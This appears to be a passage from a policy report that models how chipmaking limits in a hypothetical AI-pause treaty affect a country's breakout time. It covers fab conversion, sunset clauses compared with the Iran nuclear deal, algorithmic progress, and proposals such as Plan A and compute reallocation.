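Many 28 nm processes use immersion DUV scanners, which can also make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. A fab converted to 28 nm production may therefore still have the scanners it needs to make a cruder accelerator, even without getting its EUV scanners back.

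The danger depends on how many remain. Suppose a 28 nm wafer needs 10 immersion exposures and a seven-nanometre wafer made without EUV needs 60. A fab with just enough immersion scanners for 10,000 mature wafers a month could process only 1,667 seven-nanometre wafers. At the yield and performance estimated earlier for Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would provide the equivalent of 16,000 H100s a month. If the fab needed 12 months to deliver its first accelerators, a million H100-equivalents would take:

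T = 12 + 1,000,000 / 16,000 = 12 + 62.5 = 74.5 months

If the fab had instead kept enough immersion scanners for 10,000 seven-nanometre wafers, it could make 96,000 H100-equivalents a month and T would be only 22.4 months. The difference matters most for a country that can't replace its EUV scanners. A country that could replace them within 18 months would use the seven-nanometre process only until the new ones arrived, and the extra immersion scanners would save it about a month.

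The treaty should therefore require a calculation of how many immersion scanners the permitted products need and treat the rest as surplus. The calculation must also cover growth, because T would fall from 74.5 months to 43.3 if the owner doubled its mature output to 20,000 wafers a month and bought the scanners to match.

A stricter treaty could require conversion to 65 nm or above. Chipmakers can print those chips with dry scanners, so the fab would have no lawful need for immersion scanners. But it could no longer sell 28 nm chips, and many of its customers would have to redesign their products or find another supplier.

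### What the engineers remember

After conversion, the country still has people who know how to run a five-nanometre process. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules cover buildings, equipment and chemicals, but they don't limit what a plant's chemists may know or where they may work. A fab's engineers could similarly keep their notes, or at least remember which solutions failed.

The example assumes that this knowledge survives, since it allows only two months to restore the process once the tools are in place. If the engineers had to redevelop the process and needed another 12 months, T would be 32.3 months instead of 20.3. Retained skills could therefore shorten breakout by as much time as the conversion adds.

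Inspectors could watch staff erase the fab's advanced recipes, but they could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy. A ban on pilot runs would be more useful, because engineers can't stay in practice on machines the fab no longer has. The fab would also lose skills as people changed jobs. If a tenth of the original engineers left each year, about 35% would remain after ten years, and their knowledge would be increasingly out of date.

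Closing a fab instead of converting it could push its engineers into covert or rival chipmaking projects at home or abroad. Former ASML employees helped to build China's prototype EUV scanner. A converted fab gives engineers lawful work at a site that inspectors visit. Some would still leave, because a specialist in five-nanometre transistors has better prospects at another advanced fab than on a line making car chips.

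### Whether mature chips can pay for the fab

Older chips bring in much less money. Suppose a 5 nm wafer sells for $16,000 and a 28 nm wafer for $3,000. The base-case fab's revenue would fall from $160 million a month to $30 million, or to $60 million if it used its spare tools to start 20,000 mature wafers a month. The owner would lose $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion in revenue a year. Its customers would lose about 5.8 million phone processors a month and gain older chips, which other fabs may already make in sufficient numbers.

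Demand for mature chips rises and falls. Hua Hong's full order books in 2026 suggest one more fab could have found customers, but the OECD describes growing concern about excess capacity in older chips. Converting every three- and five-nanometre fab would add roughly 370,000 mature wafers a month at the output Epoch AI estimated for late 2025, even without using the fabs' spare tools. Prices would almost certainly fall, and some of the first fabs to close might be older ones that never posed a breakout risk.

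A converted fab also can't sell to every buyer of 28 nm or 40 nm chips. According to the OECD, a company with a power-management chip designed for one foundry's 40 nm process would gain little from another foundry's 40 nm process for radio chips. The fab would have to develop the right process and persuade customers to adapt their designs. Car companies would then want months of reliability tests before buying.

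The conversion would be harder to reverse if the fab made power chips from silicon carbide or gallium nitride. These materials perform much better than silicon in certain power and radio chips, but the OECD notes that manufacturers using them are only now moving from 150 mm to 200 mm wafers. The base-case fab uses 300 mm wafers, so its owner would have to replace or modify much of its equipment. The government would then need far more than a few scanners to resume making accelerators, but the owner would be paying for almost a new fab.

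Someone would have to cover the losses from conversion. The Chemical Weapons Convention generally made each state pay for destroying its own plants and for the inspections, which was easier to justify for weapons than for a profitable phone-chip business. Other parties could share the cost or guarantee to buy some of the converted fab's output. Without such support, the owner might close the fab after a few years, and the treaty body would have to decide what to do with the remaining tools before someone bought them.

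## Expiry dates and the loss of breakout time

If a treaty has a sunset clause, the requirement to keep a fab converted ends on a fixed date, after which the owner may lawfully buy advanced tools again. A limit can also stay in force but lose its effect, because better algorithms, chips and tools let a country do more with the capacity it has kept. Negotiators can plan for an expiry date because they choose it, but technical progress has no agreed timetable. At recent rates, it could take less than two years for that progress to cancel most of the breakout time that a capacity cap adds.

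### Iran's schedule

The limits in Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement were due to end in stages. The table draws on Iran Watch, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

| After | What changed for Iran |
|---|---|
| 8 years | It could start making a limited number of advanced centrifuges |
| 8.5 years | It could test up to 30 each of two advanced models |
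| 10 years | The cap of 5,060 working centrifuges ended, and it could install advanced ones |
| 15 years | The limits on enrichment level and uranium stocks ended, as did the ban on enrichment at Fordow |
| 20 years | Inspectors stopped watching the production of centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | Inspectors stopped monitoring uranium mills |
| Never | Iran still had to obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept its inspections |

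The one-year breakout time was one of the ten-year provisions. President Barack Obama told NPR in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15, advanced centrifuges might have cut the breakout time almost to zero. The State Department said afterwards that he had meant a future without an agreement.

In October 2015 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called for a capacity of 190,000 separative work units a year within 15 years. The centrifuges Iran could run under the agreement produced only about 5,000. Iran Watch, which was critical of the deal, calculated that once Iran could expand, 190,000 units would be enough for about 47 bombs a year, or one every eight days, at 4,000 units per bomb. Khamenei's figure was a political target, and nobody knew whether Iran's engineers could meet it.

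### For and against sunsets

A government will give up capacity for ten years more readily than forever. The parties to the Iran agreement described its limits as the start of a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial nuclear programme, after which they would treat Iran like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An expiry date can also remove limits that no longer make sense, since a cap based on today's scanners may not suit the fabs of 2040.

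The main argument against expiry dates is that a government can comply until the limits expire and then expand without breaking any rule. Iran Watch notes that after 15 years Iran could have lawfully made weapons-grade uranium. Other governments would still have seen the danger, but they would have had no violation of the agreement to cite when asking for sanctions.

The order in which limits end also matters. Iran could start building advanced centrifuges two years before the cap on installed ones ended. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the cap ended. A chip treaty could repeat the mistake by capping a fab's tools for ten years but letting the owner buy new ones from year eight. The owner could store the new tools and start installing them when the cap ended. If installation took nine months, the base-case fab would then be back at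 full capacity, with a breakout time of 8.3 months or less, and its owner would have complied throughout. It would be safer to let owners bring back sealed tools a few at a time, and to end the limits on buying and making new tools last.

Expiry dates are harder to justify for limits on chips than for limits on uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same over 15 years, but the number of accelerators needed for a dangerous training run will probably fall. A chip limit that expires after ten years may therefore end when a small amount of capacity is more dangerous than at any earlier point in the treaty.

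### What happened in October 2025

Iran's nuclear agreement broke down long before most of its limits were due to end. The United States left in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July. France, Britain and Germany then accused Iran of violating the agreement and brought back UN sanctions in late September.

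The UN resolution endorsing the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement was due to end on 18 October 2025. TRT World's *Iran says 2015 nuclear pact expired, reaffirms diplomatic aims* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign ministry said that day it considered all the provisions terminated, including the restrictions on its nuclear programme. The 15-year limits were supposed to last about five more years, and some of the monitoring about fifteen. Staggered dates gave the other parties little protection once Iran rejected the whole agreement.

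Governments still disagree about what expired. Iran's foreign minister told the UN that the end of the 2015 nuclear agreement made the renewed sanctions "null and void" (Observador, *Irão anuncia que expirou acordo de 2015 para restringir programa nuclear*, 2025). Almost a year later, Russia and China ended a Security Council mandate for independent monitoring of the sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). They too argued that the agreement had removed all UN measures. A chip treaty with an expiry date should therefore state whether penalties that began before that date continue after it.

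New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, also had a fixed term. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. *Introducing Plan A* notes that tensions over Ukraine led to its suspension in 2023, before it expired in 2026. Keeping its limits legally binding after that would have required a new agreement between governments already in dispute.

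### How technology shortens breakout

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level, so a country needs fewer chips and Q falls. Better chip designs raise R if the parties count output in H100-equivalents. Improved chipmaking tools can also raise R, and a domestic toolmaker can shorten d by replacing missing machines sooner.

Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. They take the figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study's 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equivalent to about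 two years of ordinary progress.

If Q falls by a factor of g each year, breakout time after n years is:

T = d + Q / (R × gⁿ)

For the base-case fab with a quarter of its tools, and g = 3:

After one year: T = 6 + 333,333 / 110,000 = 9.0 months

After two years: T = 6 + 111,111 / 110,000 = 7.0 months

The fab's breakout time, T, starts at 15.1 months and falls by 6.1 months in the first year, although nobody has added a tool or broken a rule. At the slow end of the range, T is 11.0 months after one year and 8.8 after two. At the fast end, it is 7.7 and 6.3. Even at the slowest estimated rate, most of the gain from the cap is lost within two years.

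Better chips would make breakout time shrink faster. If new designs also raised each accelerator's performance by 30% a year, the fab's breakout time would be 8.3 months after one year and 6.6 months after two.

These figures apply to an observer who fears a single dangerous training run. If the observer instead fears losing a race, Q need not fall if every country has the same algorithms, because a million accelerators are still about 5% of the world total. Q would fall if one country discovered a better method and kept it secret.

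Hidden chips also become more important as Q falls. If Q falls threefold a year, it drops from a million to 100,000 in about two years and to 10,000 in a little over four. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a country could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so by then limits on its fabs might no longer delay its breakout.

### Why delay lasts longer than a cap

The table shows how the base-case fab's breakout time, in months, would change under several provisions if Q fell threefold a year and all else stayed the same.

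| Provision | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Three quarters of tools sealed | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Three quarters of tools destroyed | 15.1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Packaging capped at 50,000 a month | 26.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Fab converted to a mature node | 20.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 18.1 |

A cap adds less breakout time when a country needs fewer accelerators, while conversion adds the same delay however many it needs. The packaging cap initially gives almost six months more breakout time than conversion, but after a year it gives six months less.

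The fall in Q also weakens the case for destroying tools. After one year, Q is low enough that sealing the tools delays breakout as much as scrapping them would, and sealing lets the owner keep them.

Conversion's 18-month delay could also shrink, because 12 of those months are for obtaining and installing new tools. If a domestic manufacturer cut that to three months, T after two years would be 9.3 months instead of 18.3. China has begun making immersion scanners and is working on EUV, so a treaty that relies on missing tools must also limit toolmaking. Better algorithms don't directly shorten the wait for a scanner, although AI might eventually help engineers build one.

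The immersion scanners left in a converted fab are another risk. At the original Q, a breakout using them would take 74.5 months, so other parties could reasonably ignore it. After three years, Q would have fallen to about 37,000, and the same scanners could produce that many accelerators by month 14.3, before the replacement advanced tools produced their first in month 18. Inspectors would therefore have to review equipment that seemed harmless when the treaty began.

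### Scheduled tightening

The parties could agree in advance to lower the cap each year. To keep T at 15.1 months while Q fell threefold a year, they would have to cut the fab's wafer capacity from 2,500 a month to 833 after one year and 278 after two. The fab would then make about 160,000 phone processors a month, compared with 5.8 million before the treaty, and its owner would almost certainly close it.

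Tightening is more practical if the treaty also slows algorithmic progress. If research limits reduced the rate to, for illustration, 1.2-fold a year, the parties could hold T at 15.1 months by gradually lowering the cap to about 1,000 wafers a month over five years. They could also schedule a switch from a cap to conversion after the first years, which would give the owner time to find customers for older chips.

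With a fixed timetable, companies know what to expect, but the timetable relies on a forecast of algorithmic progress. The cap will be too loose if algorithms improve faster than the negotiators assumed, and the fab will lose production for no benefit if algorithms improve more slowly.

### Limits that a technical body can change

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let officials adjust some limits as technology changes. Under Article XIII, the technical body could test AI models that parties had trained within the limits, to see how much capability a given amount of computing now produces. If waiting would pose a security risk, Article III would let the body's director-general immediately change the thresholds for training runs, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would expire after 30 days unless the Executive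 Council approved them, and either the United States or China could block approval.

The emergency power doesn't cover the cap on AI chip production, which the Council would have to set by consensus. This gap is significant because evidence that justifies a lower training threshold would usually justify a lower cap too. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, though according to its notes the interval may need to be shorter. If Q fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences.

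Extending the emergency power to fabs would be difficult. A new training threshold applies as soon as officials announce it, but removing a scanner takes much longer than 30 days, and nobody would destroy a machine under an order that might lapse. The director-general could instead order a fab to stop using certain tools while the Council decides, and inspectors could seal those tools in place. This would add little breakout time by itself, since engineers could break the seals and restart the machines, but it would stop the fab from building up a stock of chips.

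A government will also hesitate to let an official shut part of its most valuable factory. The treaty could limit each emergency cut to, say, a tenth of a fab's tools, and provide compensation for the owner if the Council later reversed the cut.

### Renewal by default

A government that wants to end fixed-term limits only has to refuse to renew them, whereas under a treaty of unlimited duration it has to withdraw openly and explain why. Scher and colleagues' draft has unlimited duration, like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The INF Treaty also had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019.

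States that refuse a permanent limit might accept one that renews automatically every five years unless a party objects a year beforehand. The other parties would then learn of the objection while the limit still applied.

The Iran agreement used a default differently. If a party complained and the dispute procedure failed, sanctions returned unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. A chip treaty could apply the same rule to any relaxation of a cap, with the stricter limit returning unless the parties voted to keep the looser one. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result in Iran's case, and a government could likewise refuse to give up its extra tools.

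### Expiry tied to conditions

A treaty could end its limits when the danger has passed instead of on a set date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a research field with years of success in making AI systems safe, agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions fit the treaty's purpose much better than a date does, but experts may disagree for decades about whether they have been met, and a fab owner would not know when it could expand again.

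Under the Iran agreement, some sanctions were due to end after eight years, or sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The eight-year date applied even if the agency never reached that conclusion, so the condition could only help Iran. A chip treaty could instead allow a limit to be relaxed only after a set date and with the inspectors' approval.

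Negotiators can also attach conditions to a short extension. In September 2025 the three European governments offered to delay the return of sanctions for up to six months, according to Reporter.gr's *Επαναφέρονται οι κυρώσεις του ΟΗΕ στο Ιράν* (2025). In return, the governments asked Iran to readmit inspectors, address concerns about its enriched uranium and join talks with the United States. The parties failed to agree before the deadline. An extension is probably easier to arrange a year before a limit ends than in the last month.

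### Longer notice of withdrawal

A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, as the Outer Space Treaty does. If a party with a quarter of its tools obeyed every limit during that year, the others would have 12 months plus its breakout time. Even after two years of threefold progress, when its breakout time would be seven months, the others would have 19 months.

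The extra time is useful only if the notice period stops preparations as well as production. Otherwise the government could spend the year designing an accelerator, ordering photomasks and training engineers. In the base case, it could finish the work that takes up the first two months of the delay before it left the treaty. Notice should therefore trigger more frequent inspections, a freeze on tool purchases and a reduction in stocks of chemicals and memory.

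Requiring two years' notice of withdrawal would give the other parties more time, but it might discourage states from joining. A government in a hurry might also break the treaty outright instead of waiting. Because a government can ignore any notice period, the parties should not count it as breakout time.

### How long the limits have to last

*Introducing Plan A* gives the loss of control over time as a reason to use the agreement quickly. Besides the risks of collapse and hidden chips, Scott Alexander notes that chips and algorithms keep improving. He expects that university-level hardware could eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Countries that distrust each other could then no longer verify an agreement, because anyone might hide a few small supercomputers. He thinks some cheap measures could slow this progress, but stopping it might require authoritarian controls or a general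 economic slowdown.

Plan A aims to finish within "a decade or two". The United States and China would raise the permitted level of AI capability together from the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would work on making more advanced AI safe, and in the scenario this work succeeds around 2040. On this view, an expiry date after the work was finished would do little harm, but a ten-year limit that ended sooner would lapse when the parties most needed it.

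Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they would restrict research as well as chips. If Q fell threefold a year for ten years, it would drop from a million accelerators to 17, about the size of the smallest cluster their draft would monitor. Nobody can be confident that the trend would continue for that long. But if it did, no limit on fabs could offset it, and a treaty meant to last decades would depend mainly on whether its research ban worked.

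## Combining the provisions and getting states to agree to them

A treaty would probably use several provisions at once, but the delays each would cause alone don't simply sum. Suppose the base-case country may package only 50,000 accelerators a month, which gives a T of 26 months. If the treaty also cuts wafer capacity to a quarter, the fab can still make dies for 110,000 accelerators a month. Packaging remains the slowest step, so T stays at 26 months.

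The wafer cut is a safeguard in case new packaging lines open. In the table, unpackaged dies and memory accumulate until a new line opens and raises packaging capacity to 440,000 a month.

| New line starts delivering | T with the packaging cap alone | T with the wafer cut as well |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 8.3 months | 15.1 months |
| Month 12 | 13.6 months | 15.1 months |
| Month 18 | 18.9 months | 18.9 months |
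| Never | 26.0 months | 26.0 months |

A line could open by month 6 only if the government had built most of it before withdrawing. If construction lasts beyond about month 14, the wafer cut does not increase T for a breakout quantity of one million accelerators. The cut helps much more against a long build-up. With a breakout quantity of five million and a new line in month 24, it raises T from 33.3 months to 51.5.

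Delays can overlap in the same way. Slow work on photomasks lengthens breakout in a fab that has kept its tools. In a fab converted to a mature node, engineers can make the masks while they wait for new tools, so slower mask work may add nothing to the 20.3 months.

The effects of a longer delay and a lower output rate do add together. If the converted fab can replace only a quarter of its advanced capacity, T is 18 + 9.1 = 27.1 months. That is 18.8 months longer than the base case, with 12 months from the conversion and 6.8 from the lower rate.

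Sealed storage and input limits strengthen each other. Suppose inspectors seal three quarters of the fab's tools, and the fab may store photoresist and other inputs for 15,000 wafers, which is six months' supply for the remaining tools. A government that seizes the sealed tools still has inputs for only 660,000 accelerators, so it can't make a million accelerators unless it finds another supplier. If none of the tools were sealed, the same stock would last six weeks, and few owners would accept such a small reserve.

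### A reversible package and an irreversible one

The reversible package puts three quarters of the fab's tools into sealed storage, along with all packaging machines beyond those needed for 50,000 accelerators a month. It also limits stored inputs to enough for 15,000 wafers. After a breakout, the sealed fab tools yield their first accelerators in month 13, as before, and the sealed packaging machines are back in service in time to deliver accelerators in month 9.

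Under the irreversible package, the fab converts to making 28 nm chips, and its owner scraps the advanced tools and the surplus packaging machines. The first accelerators come in month 18 if foreign suppliers will sell replacements, or in month 60 if the country must develop its own. Full packaging capacity is ready by then. All these times are invented. Both packages keep stocks of accelerators, dies and memory close to zero.

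| Package | The country's position | T for one million | T for five million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.3 months | 17.4 months |
| Reversible | It can replace its inputs | 13.5 months | 22.6 months |
| Reversible | It can't replace them | Never | Never |
| Irreversible | It can buy new tools | 20.3 months | 29.4 months |
| Irreversible | It must develop new tools | 62.3 months | 71.4 months |

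The reversible package is the stronger one for a country that depends on imported photoresist, provided that every supplier stops deliveries and nobody has hidden a larger stock. It adds only about five months to the breakout time of a country with its own chemical suppliers.

The reversible package cuts output by 4.3 million phone processors a month and the irreversible one by 5.8 million, though the converted fab makes older chips instead. If the country can replace what it loses, each month of added breakout time means losing about 820,000 phone processors a month under the reversible package and 480,000 under the irreversible one. Sealing only the packaging machines would not affect phone production and would raise T to 10.9 months, an increase half as large as the reversible package's.

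Companies that need accelerators would bear the cost of that cheaper version. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production is replacing electricity as the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. *Measured from the feed* (2026) notes that new packaging and memory plants take years to build. It also forecasts that the move to three-nanometre processes will raise AI's share of advanced logic considerably, so a wafer cut would increasingly affect AI companies as well as phone buyers.

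Inspectors would have more ongoing work under the reversible package, because they would have to monitor the seals, an advanced fab, a packaging plant and stores of chemicals. Conversion would require most of their effort at the start, when they would have to confirm that the scrapped parts were genuine. But scrapping the tools also removes the warning that broken seals would give.

The choice also depends on how many accelerators a dangerous project would need. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 accelerators were enough, T would be 6.2 months with no limits, 8.0 with the reversible package and at least 18.2 with the irreversible one.

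### What the other parties can do with the time

*AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. Unlike T, this is the time a skilled team would need to get from the AI capabilities that a pause allows to gravely dangerous ones. The recommended margin is meant to leave slow institutions at least one real year to react, even if the estimate is badly wrong. The essay also shows how limits on chips and on AI models can substitute for each other. A pause that permits a more capable model might need to halve the number of chips each developer may hold to keep the same breakout time.

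For a fab, training time is added to T. If Fithian's estimate is a fair guide, a country that finished its accelerators in month 13.5 would need another four to six months for a training run, even if a data centre were ready. The other parties could use the whole period to respond, but some responses would take effect much faster than others.

Detection can be quick, but agreeing on what happened may then take months. Breaking a seal triggers an automatic alert, and MIRI says its draft treaty provides for challenge inspections within 24 hours when credible concerns arise.

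Cutting off supplies is the easiest response to prepare, because suppliers can agree on it before anyone withdraws. The parties can also agree on sanctions in advance, but they work only if they change the government's mind or deprive it of something the breakout needs.

The other parties could also expand production, but a longer T doesn't always help them catch up. Suppose a second country has twice the first one's capacity, is under the same limits, and starts its breakout three months later. The table shows how many months after the first country's decision each country would have a million accelerators.

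| Limits on both countries | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Three quarters of tools destroyed | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| Fabs converted to a mature node | 20.3 | 22.1 |

Caps that keep output low let the larger country overtake a rival that broke out first, because it gains on that rival every month that both are producing. Conversion preserves most of the first country's head start, since both must wait equally long for tools. A party that would respond to a breakout by matching it should therefore prefer caps, while one that relies on diplomacy or force gains more from conversion.

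### Whether a longer breakout deters

A government has less reason to break out if it expects others to stop it before it finishes. Added months therefore matter far more when they raise T above the time the other parties need to respond effectively. If that time is 12 months, raising T from 8.3 to 10.5 months does little to deter a breakout, but raising it to 13.5 months might deter one.

Iran's case suggests that 12 months may be optimistic, since about six years passed between its first breaches of the nuclear agreement and the return of UN sanctions. A few extra months of breakout time would have made little difference with a delay that long. The dispute was unusual because the United States had left the agreement first, so the other parties disagreed about who was to blame. Automatic penalties would shorten such delays, but they could punish a country over a misunderstanding.

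Another danger is that a breakout starts a race. MIRI acknowledges that states with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't certain they can stop a forbidden project. A longer T reduces this risk in one way, because governments with a year or more can investigate a suspicious shipment before they act. But if each side expects the other to leave eventually, both will want to leave first, and under strict conversion the side that leaves second will find it hard to catch up. Limits that let a late starter catch up may therefore prevent a race better than limits that maximise T.

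Slowing declared fabs could also encourage a state to build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could hide a frontier fab today, which makes this unlikely for now. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that new chip production is much easier to track than chips already sold. It also raises the speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that doesn't need huge fabs.

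A state is more likely to hide a packaging line or a store of scanner mirrors than an entire fab, and either would shorten a later open breakout. Controls on toolmaking slow both secret production and open breakout, since secret and declared fabs need the same scanners. They do not address the separate risk that a government seizes a foreign-owned fab on its soil.

Lengthening breakout could plausibly deter states from attempting it, but this is unproven. Deterrence depends on the other parties having agreed beforehand how they would respond. A treaty that added ten months to breakout without such an agreement might deter less than one that added five months with it.

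### Unequal burdens and possible trades

If two countries remove the same percentage of their chipmaking tools, the one with more capacity can still break out much faster. Suppose one country has the base-case fab, another has ten like it, and both permanently remove three quarters of their tools. The smaller country's T rises to 15.1 months, but the larger one can still make 1.1 million accelerators a month and has a T of 6.9 months. To reach 15.1 months, the larger country would have to remove 97.5% of its tools.

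The provisions also affect different industries.

| Provision | Who gives up most | What might make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States lose installed tools; China loses mainly future ones | China also stops making immersion scanners |
| Input limits | Countries that import photoresist and gases | Guaranteed deliveries while they comply |
| Packaging abroad | Countries that make dies but must rely on foreign plants, including the United States | Guaranteed return of finished accelerators |
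| Conversion to mature nodes | Owners of advanced fabs and their phone customers | Shared compensation and purchase guarantees |

An EUV ban by itself would seem to favor China, which would give up a prototype while its rivals dismantled working fabs. If China also stopped expanding its supply of immersion scanners, it would give up something it is starting to rely on. In return, it would probably ask for dependable imports of phone processors and an end to some export controls.

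Input limits could give both Japan and China a reason to stay in the treaty. Japan dominates photoresist, and Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* lists rare earths among the materials whose control could support a pause on AI training. Japan could guarantee deliveries of photoresist, and China deliveries of rare earths. Either state would then risk losing the other's deliveries if it left, although an unrelated dispute could interrupt both.

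Access to computing power is another inducement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they accept international safeguards. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers, so a few exporting countries could enforce this condition.

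Imported accelerators would shorten a member's breakout if the member kept them after withdrawing. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's own computing clusters instead of exporting chips to them, which could leave a withdrawing member with no imported chips. Members would then depend on other governments for a service that might become essential to their economies.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* rejects this kind of exchange and proposes banning all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A ban might lengthen China's breakout time without its consent, but China would have no reason to admit inspectors and a stronger reason to make its own scanners.

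### How far to restrict the supply of chips

MIRI's approach is to supervise chip production, with a halt as the fallback. This preserves AI services and lets members replace old chips. It also puts pressure on countries outside the agreement, because their chips wear out or become obsolete while members control the supply of new ones. Its weakness is that members keep their fabs, which they could use to break out.

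Plan A allows the chip supply to grow in return for audits. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends its rules by comparing them with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which must be made in registered, inspected factories. He guesses that the rules would raise AI chip prices by a few percent and make the industry one of the most heavily regulated, without requiring surveillance of ordinary computer users.

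The plan also spreads computing power. It forecasts that in 2035 about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. This makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it gives more countries a stock of accelerators. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt those chips remotely, though not any made after a breakout.

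Plan A considers limiting phone and computer production because people could train AI on the devices themselves. It estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If production were heading for about twice today's level, governments might cap it with tradable permits or have companies redesign the chips. Permits would do little to lengthen breakout because they would leave the fabs' spare tools in place.

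Some contributors to Plan A would prefer a variant with much tighter limits on chips and less effort to keep algorithms from improving. One of them thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Caps on fabs fit that approach well, but the approach must still work as better algorithms shrink the breakout quantity.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a more selective restriction, a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. It would stop production of chips that can train new models but allow chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint, members of the group suggest building an approved model's structure and weights directly into such a chip. The plan is easier to accept than a full halt because users would keep today's AI.

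The hardwired pause could also leave fabs closer to breakout than a phone-only rule would. If the permitted chips use HBM and advanced packaging, the country keeps a complete accelerator supply chain and needs only a training-capable design and its photomasks. But chips with the model built in may need less external memory, in which case a treaty could keep HBM capacity low and slow a switch back to training chips.

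Others think Plan A is too permissive in principle. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts the plan would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but fears such an agreement would be unstable.

Some critics reject the premise of Plan A. The journalist Timothy Lee, also quoted by thezvi, finds the plan implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Others expect no superintelligence soon, or see controls on computing as authoritarian. Someone who thinks no realistic number of accelerators is dangerous has no breakout quantity to put in the formula, and will see no benefit to offset the loss of phone processors. thezvi disagrees with these critics but says that people who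 hold their views should oppose Plan A.

### Government positions and proposals for pacing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, do not support a slowdown. Nautilus reported in autumn 2026 that both had refused to slow AI through regulation. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump strongly opposes both pacing frontier AI and any binding AI rules. China's investment in its own scanners suggests that it would resist provisions that made it permanently dependent on foreign suppliers.

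The United States has accepted strict rules for chip exports. Alexander says that in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, vouch for the physical security of those further down the supply chain, and have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. The rules show that the US government will regulate chips closely when it sees an advantage, but they don't limit American fabs.

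The new Congress may want more. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. An AI bill might get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. He expects both parties to support stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling, which he thinks would improve the American position in treaty talks. But the president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can only approve or reject them.

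Recent proposals therefore concentrate on how companies use the chips they have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use their computing power to run existing ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing needs audited reports of how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company could obey the rules on some chips and do forbidden work on others.

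Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure:

1. The company logs every computing job, with its user, type of chip and hours of use.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.
4. It moves computing power from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

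Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. A 15% cap would force it to move 49% of its total computing power to other work. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its successors. They don't think that delay is enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put Plan A or a shutdown into effect.

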